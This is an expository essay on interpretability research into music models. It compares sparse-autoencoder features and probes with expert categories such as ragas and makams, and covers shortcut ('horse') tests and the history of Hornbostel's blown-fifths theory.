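# When a Model's Learned Features Do Not Match Expert Categories: Evidence from Music

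## Learned features, expert categories and the ways they disagree

The patterns a machine-learning model learns from music do not always match the categories that musicians and scholars use. In *Computational music analysis from first principles*, Tymoczko and Newman (2024) gave a statistical model the notes of 371 hymn settings by Johann Sebastian Bach and had it find three types of chord, without specifying what the types should be. Two were the major and minor chords found in textbooks, but the third combined diminished and dominant chords, which textbooks treat separately.

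Results like this are common in interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the inside of trained models to find out what they have learned. The odd category might reveal a defect in the model or a bias in the textbook. It might also be a concept that nobody had named, or one of several reasonable ways to sort the same material. Music is a good field in which to investigate these possibilities because its experts have a centuries-old technical vocabulary and have long argued over whether the Western part of it fits music from elsewhere.

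### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) examines MusicGen, a program that generates music. In the larger version of MusicGen, each list has 2,048 numbers and represents about 20 milliseconds of sound. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that becomes active for some inputs and not for others, and a direction is a fixed set of proportions across the whole list. A single number often responds to several unrelated things rather than to one thing, such as drums or loudness. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than the list has numbers because the features can overlap (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature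 Superposition in Neural Networks*).

The usual tool for finding features without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. Its encoder takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list z, the sparse code, which has one entry per feature and is nearly all zeros. Its decoder holds one direction for every feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's entry in z and adds up the results, to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can. In symbols,

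z = σ(Ux + b),  x̂ = Dz + c,

where U and D are tables of learned weights, the columns of D are the feature directions, b and c are learned constants, and σ is a step that sets negative or small values to zero. Training adjusts all of these to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z).

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The other term adds a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Singh and colleagues kept only the 32 or 100 largest entries of z, out of as many as 65,536.

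No term in this loss refers to music. People (or other models) name the features afterwards, usually by collecting the clips that activate a feature most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Analysts can easily introduce their own categories at this step. Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment with the language model BERT in which annotators found a common pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of the model, and in 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random.

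The penalty on active features also has a side effect called absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for plucked strings in general and another for harpsichords. A harpsichord clip should activate both, for a penalty of two units. But if the harpsichord feature's direction includes the plucked-string direction, that feature can reconstruct the clip alone. The plucked-string feature then fails to activate on harpsichords, and the penalty falls to one unit with no loss of accuracy. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves, for a simple two-feature SAE, that the sparsity term rewards this whenever one feature implies another. Absorption also occurs in practice. Shi and colleagues report a feature in the language model Gemma 2 that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word activates instead.

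With a probe, the researcher instead chooses a concept in advance, such as the key of a piece, labels a set of clips with it, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. Singh and colleagues distinguish probing, which tests whether a model encodes a known concept, from discovery, which identifies the concepts it encodes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random weights. An SAE can reveal concepts that nobody looked for, but it detects already named concepts poorly. In a comparison across 500 concepts in language models that Shi and colleagues review, probes and other supervised methods outperformed SAE features.

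### Expert categories and the terms of music

An expert taxonomy is the set of categories that specialists use to sort the objects in their field, such as the botanist's species or the music theorist's keys. It is based on an ontology, the set of kinds of thing that a person, theory or model treats as existing. A person can be right or wrong about the key of a given piece only if their ontology includes keys.

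*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an incomplete ontology with the example of a believer in a flat earth. This person navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole, and expects one to grow as the other shrinks. But a diver who descends towards the centre of the earth gets nearer to both. The two concepts behave inconsistently until the navigator adds a third, depth. In simulations of this example, the researchers could detect the missing concept when they compared directions by their effect on the model's predictions, but not reliably from the plain angles between the directions.

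Pitch is how high or low a note sounds, which depends on how fast the sound vibrates. When one note vibrates twice as fast as another, the two are an octave apart, and they sound so alike that Western musicians give them the same letter name. Standard Western tuning, called twelve-tone equal temperament, divides the octave into twelve equal steps called semitones. Scholars measure finer differences in cents, which are hundredths of a semitone. A note 50 cents above C is halfway between C and C sharp, the next key on a piano.

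A scale is a set of notes ordered by pitch, usually within one octave. A mode is a scale with rules for melody, such as which notes to dwell on and how to end a phrase. Raga in India and makam in Turkey are modal systems. In Western music, a key is a major or minor scale with a home note, called the tonic. The subdominant is the fourth note of the scale, or the chord on that note. It is F in C major and D in A minor. These two keys use the same seven notes, so theorists call C major the relative major of A minor.

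The beat is the regular pulse that listeners tap a foot to. Musicians divide it into shorter spans called subdivisions, most often two, three or four per beat. Western notation treats these spans as equal by default, but performers may play them unequally.

### Five ways to disagree

Whether a model's features match expert categories depends on the taxonomy used for comparison. Musicians count the piano as one instrument, for example, but a model might split it into one feature for solo piano and another for piano in a band. Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026), in *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery*, looked for about 300 tags (genres, moods, instruments and the like) among the 4,096 features of an SAE. The underlying model places words and music in a common space, so for each tag they could pick out the features whose directions were unusually close to that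 of the word. They usually found more than one feature per tag.

However, a feature's closeness to a word is weak evidence about sound. When Guinot and colleagues tested such features on real recordings, the features separated clips with the tag from clips without it barely better than chance. Groups of features fitted jointly to rebuild the tag's direction while staying near real audio scored roughly 65 to 80%, where chance is 50%. Because the researchers set the group size, the improvement does not prove that a tag needs several features, but it does show that one should not look for them one at a time. The scatter can be far wider in language, where *AlignSAE* (2025) reports that an ordinary SAE spread each labelled concept over hundreds to thousands of features.

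Feature splitting need not reflect anything in the data. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an SAE that has one feature for commas and another for question marks, but none for punctuation in general, and notes that such fragmentation gets worse in larger SAEs. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial data set with exactly two clusters, on which a dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary over a range of sparsity penalties.

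A learned category can also merge two expert ones, as the third chord type in the Bach study does. The model in that study is far simpler than a neural network, and its chord types are not directions among activations, but they can be compared with textbook categories in the same way. The merger makes some musical sense, because the diminished chord B–D–F is the dominant chord G–B–D–F without its lowest note. Some merging was also unavoidable, because Tymoczko and Newman fixed the number of types at three and textbooks recognise more kinds of chord than that. The expert categories are not entirely firm either. The model agreed with an expert's labels for keys and chords about 88% of the time, but experts also disagree with one another, and the same paper shows three possible analyses of a single short passage.

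A feature crosses categories when it responds to some members of each category but not to all members of any. For example, a feature might respond to a slide from one note to the next. If singers use the slide in some recordings of every mode, the feature will respond to those recordings, and its responses will look random to someone who sorts recordings by mode.

A feature that nearly matches an expert category but draws the boundary in a different place is harder to notice. The plucked-string feature that does not activate on harpsichords would be one example. In *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) found another, a ring of twelve features that tracks the subdominant, except that in a minor key it tends to track the subdominant of the relative major. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect mismatches like these to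 be normal, even for concepts that people and machines appear to share. They recommend new words for the machine's versions, because researchers who borrow a familiar word tend to assume its familiar meaning.

Other features have no counterpart among the expert categories, such as one in MusicGen that responds to a single sustained note on any instrument. Experts have no name for this feature, but a few words are enough to describe it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that no one can effectively translate into human terms. It argues that interpretability rests on the conjecture that few of the concepts that matter to a model's behaviour are alien. If the conjecture is false, some features without counterparts will be impossible to explain, however much people listen.

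### Measuring agreement

Suppose that a collection holds 100 clips, 50 in mode A and 50 in mode B, and that a feature is active on 40 of the A clips and on none of the B clips. Mutual information gives one measure of how well the feature agrees with the modes. It is the amount of uncertainty about the mode that disappears once we know whether the feature is active:

I(mode; feature) = H(mode) − H(mode | feature),

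where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. With two equally common modes, H(mode) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. When the feature is active the mode is certainly A, and no uncertainty remains. When it is silent, 60 clips are left, 10 in A and 50 in B, and the uncertainty at those odds is 0.65 bits. The feature is silent 60% of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits. The feature therefore carries about 0.61 bits about the mode, out of a possible 1.

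Interpretability researchers often use the F1 score instead, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active clips that belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's clips on which the feature is active. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The same feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, so its F1 score is 0.89. The two measures can rank features differently.

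| The feature is active on | F1 for mode A | Bits about the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of A, none of B | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 20 of A, none of B | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 25 of A, 25 of B | 0.50 | 0 |
| all 100 clips | 0.67 | 0 |

A feature that is active on every clip carries no information about the mode, yet it has a higher F1 than a feature that is active on only 20 of the A clips and none of the B clips. An F1 score therefore means little without a baseline. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the score that an untrained SAE with random weights gets on the same labels. This also corrects for size, since a larger SAE has more features that could match a label by chance.

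Splitting can be handled by combining features. If one feature covers 20 of the A clips and another covers a further 20, each scores 0.57 alone, but a rule that counts a clip as A when either is active scores 0.89. Klotz and colleagues therefore let a group of features represent one label. Their procedure picks the feature that best matches the label, removes the examples it accounts for, picks the best match for the remainder, and stops when adding another feature no longer raises the F1 score. On image models, the groups consistently outperformed single features.

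A low score may also mean that the model never encoded the category in a readable form, so no SAE could recover it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) separates the two possibilities by dividing the best feature's F1 by the F1 of a probe on the same activations. If a probe reached an F1 of 0.95 on mode A, a feature at 0.57 would achieve about 60% of the probe's score. The calculation excludes categories on which the probe scores 0.6 or less.

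All these scores depend on how a feature and a label occur together, so a flute feature would score well on mode A if most of the A clips happened to be flute recordings. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute (a bird's belly is plain in one and striped in the other) and checked whether the matched features switched on and off with that attribute. Larger SAEs matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the change. The musical equivalent would be a pair of clips with the same tune on the same instrument, one in mode A and the other in mode B.

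The feature that is active on 25 clips of each mode carries 0 bits about the mode, because its activity leaves the odds between A and B even. But if those 50 clips are also the only ones that contain a certain ornament, the feature carries 1 bit about the ornament, which is the maximum. An analyst with labels for mode but not for ornaments would mistake it for noise. Low agreement with a taxonomy is therefore not evidence that a feature lacks structure, or that it has hidden structure, since a feature that switched on at random for half the clips would score about the same. Telling the two apart takes more labels or more listening. *SPARC* (2025) gives a similar warning about image labels, which are incomplete and often too coarse or too fine for the features under test. A shared label among a feature's strongest examples is neither necessary nor sufficient for the feature to have a clear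 meaning.

### Four views of a mismatch

A mismatch between a model's learned features and expert categories can be interpreted in four ways. The model may have failed to learn a sound category because of its data, design or training. The analyst's categories may be at fault because they come from a different musical tradition or a mistaken theory, and the model may have learned structure that doesn't fit them. The feature may be a new concept, a real pattern in the music that experts have not yet named and might want to adopt. Or there may be no single right taxonomy, so the model and the experts can sort the same music differently without either being wrong.

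## The view that the model is at fault

A model's features may not match expert categories because the model has learned badly. The argument for this view starts with how the features and the categories each came about. In Hindustani music, the classical tradition of North India, a singer chooses a raga before the performance and improvises within its rules. Other musicians can hear when a phrase breaks those rules, and teachers correct students who break them. A category that matched nothing audible would be hard to teach this way, and over generations musicians would probably drop it.

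Models get no such correction. Training rewards a music model for predicting missing stretches of audio, for example, and an SAE for reconstructing activations. Both can learn any pattern that helps with the task, whether or not it matters to a musician. The patterns also depend on which recordings the developers collected, and most of those are Western. On this view, experts can make mistakes, but when a musician and a model disagree about a category the musician uses every day, the model is more likely to be wrong.

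### Shortcuts and the horse test

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Controlled experiments showed that he was responding to involuntary cues from his questioners and could not answer without seeing their faces. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that rely on shortcuts, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. A shortcut is a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task.

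Bob Sturm brought the comparison to music information retrieval (MIR), the field that analyses music by computer. *On horses in MIR* (Sturm, 2014) describes a "horse" as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat, such as recognising genre, but works by using irrelevant characteristics. *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) proposes a test that follows the experiments on Hans. The researcher changes only the irrelevant characteristic of the music and sees whether the system's answers change.

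In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) applied the test to a neural network that sorted recordings into seven ballroom dances. The network correctly labeled 190 of 206 test recordings. The collection's creators meant it to test whether a system could learn rhythmic patterns, such as the cowbell on every beat in many cha-cha-chas. But each dance has a typical tempo. Sturm built a simple classifier that used only the tempo of each recording, counted at half or double speed for some dances, and it reproduced the labels about as well as the network did.

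Sturm then sped up or slowed down each recording in steps of 1%, without changing its pitch, until the network's answer changed. Changes of no more than 5 or 6% reduced its accuracy to chance. Applying the same procedure to the 16 recordings that the network had got wrong made its score perfect. Raising or lowering the pitch by as much as 16% had little effect. Speeding up a dozen of the cha-cha-chas by an average of 3.7 beats per minute was enough to change the network's answer, in most cases to tango.

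This procedure searches for a damaging change to each recording, so it exaggerates how often the network would fail on ordinary variation. Applying the same 32 tempo changes, of up to 15%, to every recording gives a fairer figure. The network still recognised 66% of the waltzes, but fewer than half of the recordings of any other dance. Sturm also tested the network on sequences of regularly spaced noise bursts, which have a speed but almost no rhythm. The network confidently assigned many of these sequences to particular dances according to their speed. Stressing every third burst, which produces the basic metre of a waltz, did not make the network noticeably more likely to classify a sequence as a waltz.

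An obvious objection is that tempo matters in ballroom dancing. Competition rules require 120 to 128 beats per minute for a cha-cha-cha, for instance. Sturm replies that the rules only govern which music competitions accept, that several recordings in the collection break them, and that the task was to recognise rhythms. The reply is fair, but the experiment established only that the network depended on tempo or something close to it. Calling tempo irrelevant also requires a judgement about what the system is for, and a system that picks practice music for dancers might do perfectly well with tempo alone. Queen Mary University of London's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, an article about Sturm's research, accepts that a horse may be completely sufficient for some applications.

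In other cases the model relies on a cue that nobody would defend. In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) shifted the pitch of recordings and showed that a genre classifier can depend on the exact frequency to which the musicians tuned. In *MMAU-Pro*, Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues (2025) gave models questions about recordings and then replaced the recordings with noise. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 47.2%, where random guessing would score 23.4%, so it could evidently answer many of the questions from their wording. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had almost the same score with real audio, 52.2%, but fell to 30.6% with noise. Accuracy on the real recordings alone would not have distinguished the two models. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) cites Sturm for the same point about genre recognition.

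The horse test works on single features as well as on whole systems. Suppose a feature is active on some recordings in each of several modes, and somebody proposes it as a new melodic category. If the feature switches off when a researcher alters the tuning or the background hiss but keeps the melody the same, that counts against the proposal. The test works even if the expert taxonomy of modes is wrong, because the researcher only has to know that hiss is not part of the melody.

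### Music missing from the training data

A model may also fail to learn a tradition's categories because its training data includes too little of that tradition's music. In *Universal Music Representations?*, Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos (2025) tested five foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for use in many tasks, on six collections of recordings. Two collections, MagnaTagATune and FMA-medium, are Western, and the other four contain Greek folk, Turkish makam, Hindustani and Carnatic (South Indian classical) music. The task was to predict tags for each recording, such as its instruments, genre, makam or raga.

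In one experiment, Papaioannou and colleagues trained a probe on each model's activations and measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen recording with a tag scores higher for that tag than a randomly chosen recording without it. Scores are given here as percentages, so chance is 50. The best model, Qwen2-Audio, scored 96.6 on FMA-medium but 82.2 on Carnatic music. A weaker model, CLAP-Music, scored 80.1 on MagnaTagATune but 61.5 on Carnatic music. The researchers conclude that the models are biased towards Western music.

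These falling scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study's baseline also did far worse on Carnatic music (73.9) than on MagnaTagATune (91.2). That baseline, VGG-ish, is a small network that was trained separately on each collection's own labels, not on a large amount of mostly Western music. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from the Carnatic recordings or their tags, which may be harder to predict.

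Comparing models on the same collection is more informative, and the study's few-shot experiment allows this with very few labels. The researchers gave each model three labelled examples per tag, including rare tags not used in earlier training. For each combination of tags, they averaged the examples' activations into a single point, called a prototype. Each new recording received the tags of the nearest prototype. The model learned nothing during this step, so it could succeed only if recordings with the same tags already lay close together in its activations. The researchers tested the models as released and after training on each collection's common tags. The table gives the best result for any foundation model, as an F1 score averaged over tags and multiplied by 100.

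| Collection | VGG-ish | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| FMA-medium (Western) | 29.1 | 40.1 |
| MagnaTagATune (Western) | 26.4 | 27.7 |
| Greek folk | 46.1 | 48.5 |
| Hindustani | 31.3 | 32.5 |
| Carnatic | 18.1 | 20.0 |
| Turkish makam | 30.1 | 28.9 |

A foundation model has a large lead only on FMA-medium. On MagnaTagATune, which is also Western, the lead is no bigger than on the Indian collections, so the split between Western and non-Western music is less clear than the study suggests. On Turkish music the small network scores higher, but by less than scores typically vary with the choice of examples. Without training on Turkish labels, none of the foundation models scored above 24.2.

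The result for Turkish music was different when labels were plentiful. A probe on MERT-95M, one of the foundation models, predicted the common Turkish tags slightly better than the small network did (ROC-AUC of 88.2 against 87.0). The activations apparently contained the information, but recordings with the same tags were not close enough together for three examples to identify them. Such a model could easily have features that cut across the local categories.

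Kumar and colleagues found that scores also vary by musical tradition, which they blame on the training data. Five models averaged 39.4% on questions about Indian music and 57.7% on Western music. But scores across all the traditions do not follow distance from the West. The models did as well on Chinese music as on Western music. They did almost as badly on European traditions, which the benchmark counts separately from Western music, as on Indian ones.

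If the problem is music missing from the training data, adding that music should help. MERT-95M had learned from about 1,000 hours of mostly Western music. In *CultureMERT*, Kanatas, Papaioannou and Potamianos (2025) trained it on 650 more hours, with 200 hours each of Turkish, Hindustani and Carnatic music and 50 hours of Greek music. The extra training used no labels, and the model learned to predict hidden parts of each recording. The researchers then trained probes on the old and new models and compared the probes' ROC-AUC.

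| Collection | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish makam | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| Hindustani | 82.4 | 88.2 |
| Carnatic | 74.9 | 79.2 |
| Greek folk | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| FMA-medium | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| MagnaTagATune | 89.6 | 89.4 |

The scores rose on all four non-Western collections and hardly moved on the Western ones, as the missing-data explanation predicts. However, the size of the gains depends on the experimental set-up. In experiments by Papaioannou and colleagues, the original MERT-95M scored 88.2 on Turkish music and 81.0 on Carnatic music, and the Carnatic score is higher than CultureMERT's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier access to information that a different probe could already find in the original model.

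It is also unclear how much the local music mattered. Kanatas and colleagues trained other versions of the model on one tradition at a time. The version trained on Carnatic music scored 88.4 on Turkish music, nearly the same as the version trained on Turkish music itself (88.7). The researchers point out that both traditions use modes, fine distinctions of pitch and improvisation. But the gain could also have come from something less specific, such as recordings without Western studio production, or from further training of any kind. Training a model on the same number of extra hours of Western music would help distinguish these explanations. The program that turns audio into the codes the model learns to predict had also learned from Western music, and the researchers left it unchanged.

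If a lack of Turkish and Indian music in the training data caused the mismatch, CultureMERT's features should match makams and ragas better than MERT's do. One could test this by training an SAE on each model with the same settings and comparing how well the best features match each makam, after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. If the match improved for makams and ragas but not for Western keys, MERT was probably at fault. If tags became easier to predict but the features matched makams no better, missing data would not explain the mismatch.

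Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Kanatas and colleagues measured only tag prediction. The nearest evidence is in *Learning to Discover* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which grouped recordings of 12 ragas by the similarity of their activations in different models. The groups from MERT and CultureMERT matched the ragas less well than those from a small network, but the small network had a large advantage because it was trained on labels for the same 12 ragas. The result suggests that training on 650 more hours of music did not organise CultureMERT's activations neatly by raga, but it does not show whether the training moved them in that direction.

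### Checking a raga model against an expert

A model might name ragas correctly for the wrong reasons. Singh and Arora (2024), in *Explainable Deep Learning Analysis for Raga Identification in Indian Art Music*, compared the passages a model relied on with those an expert would use. They started with 191 hours of Hindustani music in 501 recordings. A narrator announces the raga in many of them. Two singers, each with over ten years' experience, checked or supplied the labels for part of the collection, and a third expert reviewed all the labels.

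The researchers trained a neural network to recognise the 12 most common ragas from 30-second clips. Its input was a chromagram, which records how much energy the sound has in each of the twelve semitones at each moment, regardless of octave. Performers choose different tonics, so the researchers shifted every chromagram to a common one. The network reached an F1 score of 0.89 with this adjustment, while a network of the same design scored 0.50 without it. The network also scored 0.78 and 0.80 on recordings from two outside sources, so it had evidently learned more than the peculiarities of one archive, though the lower scores suggest that some of its success was specific to that archive.

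To find out which seconds of a clip mattered, Singh and Arora used SoundLIME, which divides the clip into 30 one-second pieces and silences 150 random combinations of them. It then fits a linear model to estimate how much each second contributed to the network's answer. A second method, GradCAM++, uses the network's gradients, which measure how strongly the answer would respond to small changes in each part of the network's activations. In 47 clips, a music expert marked the passages that would identify the raga to a specialist, such as its signature phrase.

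The measure was precision, here the share of each method's chosen seconds that fell inside the expert's passages. SoundLIME's precision was 0.68 for its single most important second and fell steadily to 0.54 for its top ten seconds. Over the same range, GradCAM++ went from 0.61 to 0.55. Singh and Arora describe these results as significant alignment with human understanding.

However, the researchers give no figure for chance, which could be high. The expert chose clips in which the marked passages lasted from about 5 to about 17 seconds out of 30. Seconds picked at random would fall inside them between 17% and 57% of the time, depending on the clip. If the average was about 11 seconds, chance would be 37%, and the network would do clearly better than chance but fall far short of full agreement. The sample also favoured the network, because the researchers gave the expert only clips that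 the network had classified correctly. In a separate example, where the network mistook the raga Bihag for the related Maru-Bihag, the overlap with the expert's passage was 12% by one method and zero by the other.

The network could rely on exactly the seconds that the expert marked and still miss part of what the expert heard there. Singh and Arora include fine shades of intonation in their description of a raga, but a chromagram with twelve values per octave discards most of them. If the network's features then failed to separate two ragas that differ mainly in intonation, the fault would lie in the design of the input. The comparison is also limited because, as Singh and Arora acknowledge, experts do not always agree on which phrases identify a raga.

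### Discovering unseen ragas

A stricter test is whether a model can find expert categories without having been given labels for them. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and Clustering of Unseen Ragas in Indian Art Music*, took a network trained to recognise 12 ragas and gave it unlabelled recordings of five others. They trained a second network to give similar activations to clips from the same recording, which must share a raga, and to clips that the original network represented similarly. They also trained it to give the least similar clips different activations. A standard clustering method then sorted the clips into groups.

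To score the groups against the expert labels, the researchers found the group that contained most of each raga's clips and counted those clips as correct. Accuracy was 79.3% with five new ragas and 55.7% with twelve. In a follow-up, Singh, Kumar and colleagues trained on labelled and unlabelled clips together and raised the score for the five ragas to 84.7%. Their method required knowing the number of ragas in advance. On five ragas from another collection, Saraga, the new method scored 71.7%, compared with 81.0% for the old one.

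This scoring assumes that the experts are right. If the network divided one raga into two coherent styles, only the larger group would count as correct. If it put two ragas into one group, there would be no score at all, because Singh, Gupta and colleagues treat a result as invalid when one group is the best match for two ragas. A method that found a real pattern across several ragas would therefore look like a failure. Recovering known categories is a reasonable goal, and the score measures how well the network does it, but the score cannot identify a new concept. It also cannot support the claim that a mismatch is an error, because it counts every mismatch as an error by definition.

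In the follow-up, Singh, Kumar and colleagues also calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how compact and well separated the groups are without using labels. The older method scored 0.85 on the five new ragas and the newer one only 0.35, although the newer one agreed better with the experts. The researchers comment that well-separated groups need not match the true ragas. They are right, but someone looking for new concepts would want to listen to the older method's groups before dismissing them.

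Defenders of expert labels can reply that without them there is no way to check for errors. Groups can be compact for many reasons, most of them musically uninteresting. Because training rewards similarity between clips from the same recording, it also rewards the network for picking up anything that stays constant in a recording, such as the singer or the sound of the room. A network that sorted clips by singer might get a high silhouette score.

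In the Saraga collection, for example, the network of Singh, Gupta and colleagues tended to confuse the ragas Shree and Marwa. This has a good musical explanation, since the two ragas share all but one of their notes, both omit the fifth when the melody ascends, and musicians perform them at the same time of day. But the recordings of the two ragas also came from the same concert and featured the same singers. The network may have detected a real similarity between the ragas, or it may have recognised the singers. The labels show this overlap in singers and concert, but not which explanation is right.

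Labels for singers and concerts can help, and using them does not assume that the raga taxonomy is correct. If the groups match these labels better than they match the ragas, the network has probably learned a shortcut. A researcher could also follow the logic of the horse test and collect recordings of Shree and Marwa by different singers at different concerts. If the network then separated the ragas by melody, with several singers in each group, the earlier confusion probably came from the choice of recordings. If it still confused the ragas, the singers would not explain the confusion. The model might still be at fault, since musicians distinguish the two ragas, but the cause would have to be something in how it represents the melodies.

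## The view that the analyst's categories are at fault

Indian musicians themselves use ragas, but many of the categories that researchers compare with a model's features come from outside the tradition being studied. A Western scholar might write down a Turkish melody using only the twelve notes of the piano, or assume that drummers in Mali divide the beat evenly. A model trained on recordings of this music could learn distinctions that these descriptions leave out. Its features would then not match the scholar's categories because the categories were wrong for the music.

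Musicologists have argued about this danger for decades. Outsiders tend to find the structure they already expect, and their results can look convincing because they are based on real measurements.

### From comparative musicology to ethnomusicology

In 1885 the British scholar Alexander Ellis published measurements of scales from many countries, expressed in cents, a unit he had devised. The scales differed so much that he thought no single law of nature could have produced them. In Berlin, Carl Stumpf, Erich von Hornbostel and others built on this approach to create comparative musicology. They worked largely from museum instruments and wax-cylinder recordings, and they described music from everywhere in the same terms, such as scale, melodic outline and metre. These shared terms made it easy to compare distant traditions, but they left out the way musicians sorted their own music.

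The Dutch scholar Jaap Kunst proposed the name ethnomusicology in 1950, arguing that the field compares no more than any other science does (quoted in Pace, 2020, *The Ethnomusicology of Western Art Music and the Application of Meta-Critical Scholarship*). Methods were changing too. Leisiö writes in *Vertailevan musiikkitieteen alkuvaiheita Euroopassa*, a Finnish account of the field's early years, that American ethnomusicologists in the 1950s were wary of European comparisons. They concentrated on one population's music at a time and began by studying it themselves. Alan Lomax, who compared singing styles worldwide, was an exception.

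Ethnomusicologists also borrowed the terms "emic" and "etic" from linguistics. Emic categories are those that insiders of a culture use, and etic categories are those that an outside analyst applies. Kenneth Pike had shortened the terms from "phonemic" and "phonetic". A phonetician can measure a puff of air after the p in "pin" that is absent after the p in "spin". English speakers treat both as the same sound, while in Hindi the difference can change one word into another.

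A Chinese flute gives a musical example. Hornbostel's *On an acoustic criterion for cultural connections* (2017), a translation of a 1911 lecture, explains what its holes are for. The player blows into the top hole. A thin membrane covers the second and alters the tone colour. The two lowest hold a cord for hanging the flute, and the rest are finger holes. Museum catalogues often gave just the total number of holes, which Hornbostel found confusing. A flute with ten holes of these kinds has six for the fingers, so sorting flutes by the total would group it with instruments that musicians play quite differently. "Hole" is an etic category here because it gives an accurate count but does not separate the four kinds of hole that the player needs to distinguish.

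An etic category is not necessarily a mistake. Hornbostel wanted to trace how instruments had travelled between peoples, so he deliberately chose a property he believed musicians ignored, the exact pitch of each note. A melody is the same whether it starts on C or F sharp, so two peoples have no musical reason to settle on the same frequencies. If they do, one may have copied the other. This argument does not require either people to care about frequencies. An analyst goes wrong by concluding from an etic pattern that the makers or players were following it.

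### The theory of blown fifths

Hornbostel made that step with panpipes. A panpipe is a row of tubes, usually closed at the bottom, that each produce one note. Blowing harder, or overblowing, makes the note jump up by about an octave and a fifth. A fifth is the distance from C up to G, and a pure fifth measures 702 cents.

In the 1911 lecture, Hornbostel compared two panpipes of the Uanána, a people of north-west Brazil, with two from Choiseul in the Solomon Islands, on the other side of the Pacific. He thought the Brazilian makers had built their scale as a chain of fourths, guided by the overblown notes. (Going up a fourth leads to a note with the same name as going down a fifth.) He calculated the chain starting from 481.5 vibrations per second and found that the higher notes of the Solomon pipes fitted it even better than those of the Brazilian pipes from which he had derived it. He suggested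 that this confirmed the chain and that the Solomon pipes were closer to the original tradition.

Over the following years he extended the chain into a general theory of scales, which he summarised in 1919. It starts from the claim that the overblown note of a closed bamboo tube is slightly flat. After subtracting the octave, the remaining interval is about 678 cents instead of 702. Hornbostel called this a blown fifth. A maker could overblow one tube, tune the next tube to the note that resulted (an octave lower, to keep the notes close together), overblow that one, and continue. Counting from the first note and removing whole octaves, the position of the note after k steps is

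position = 678 × k − 1200 × (number of whole octaves).

The first seven notes lie at 0, 678, 156, 834, 312, 990 and 468 cents. In order of pitch, they form a scale with steps of 156 and 210 cents, not far from the seven equal steps of 171 cents in Thai music. After 23 steps the chain has risen 15,594 cents, 6 cents short of 13 octaves, so it nearly closes into a cycle of 23 notes from which a maker could select many different scales.

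Hornbostel connected this cycle with the pitch pipes of ancient China and believed that instruments had carried it to Southeast Asia, the Pacific, Africa and South America. In 1921 he received several articles by Kunst with measurements of Indonesian instruments, and he was astonished at how well the measurements confirmed his theory. The theory spread among scholars, and Kunst in turn used it to explain the tunings of Java and Bali.

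Manfred Bukofzer, a German musicologist, tested the physical premise and published his results in 1936 and 1937, soon after Hornbostel's death. He measured the intervals that pipes produce when overblown and found that their size depended on the pipe's dimensions and the player's breath, so there was no constant blown fifth. The theory requires a constant fifth because errors accumulate along the chain. If the interval varied by only 5 cents, a chain of ten steps could end 50 cents from its predicted note, about the distance between neighbouring notes in the full 23-note cycle. The Royal Tropical Institute in Amsterdam still published a separate work on the subject in 1948, *Around von Hornbostel's theory of the cycle of blown fifths*, but the theory did not regain support.

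### Why good measurements did not help

Hornbostel's measurements were careful. In 1911 he held that the error in a pitch should not exceed 0.5%, or about 9 cents, and he listed the ways in which an instrument or a researcher could go wrong. But the theory was weak because it could easily fit whatever he measured. The 23 notes of the cycle are about 50 cents apart, so every pitch is within 27 cents of one of them, and a random pitch is on average about 13 cents from the nearest. Hornbostel had allowed an error of six vibrations per second for tuning and measurement together, which is about 17 cents in the middle of the range, so most random pitches would have counted as matches.

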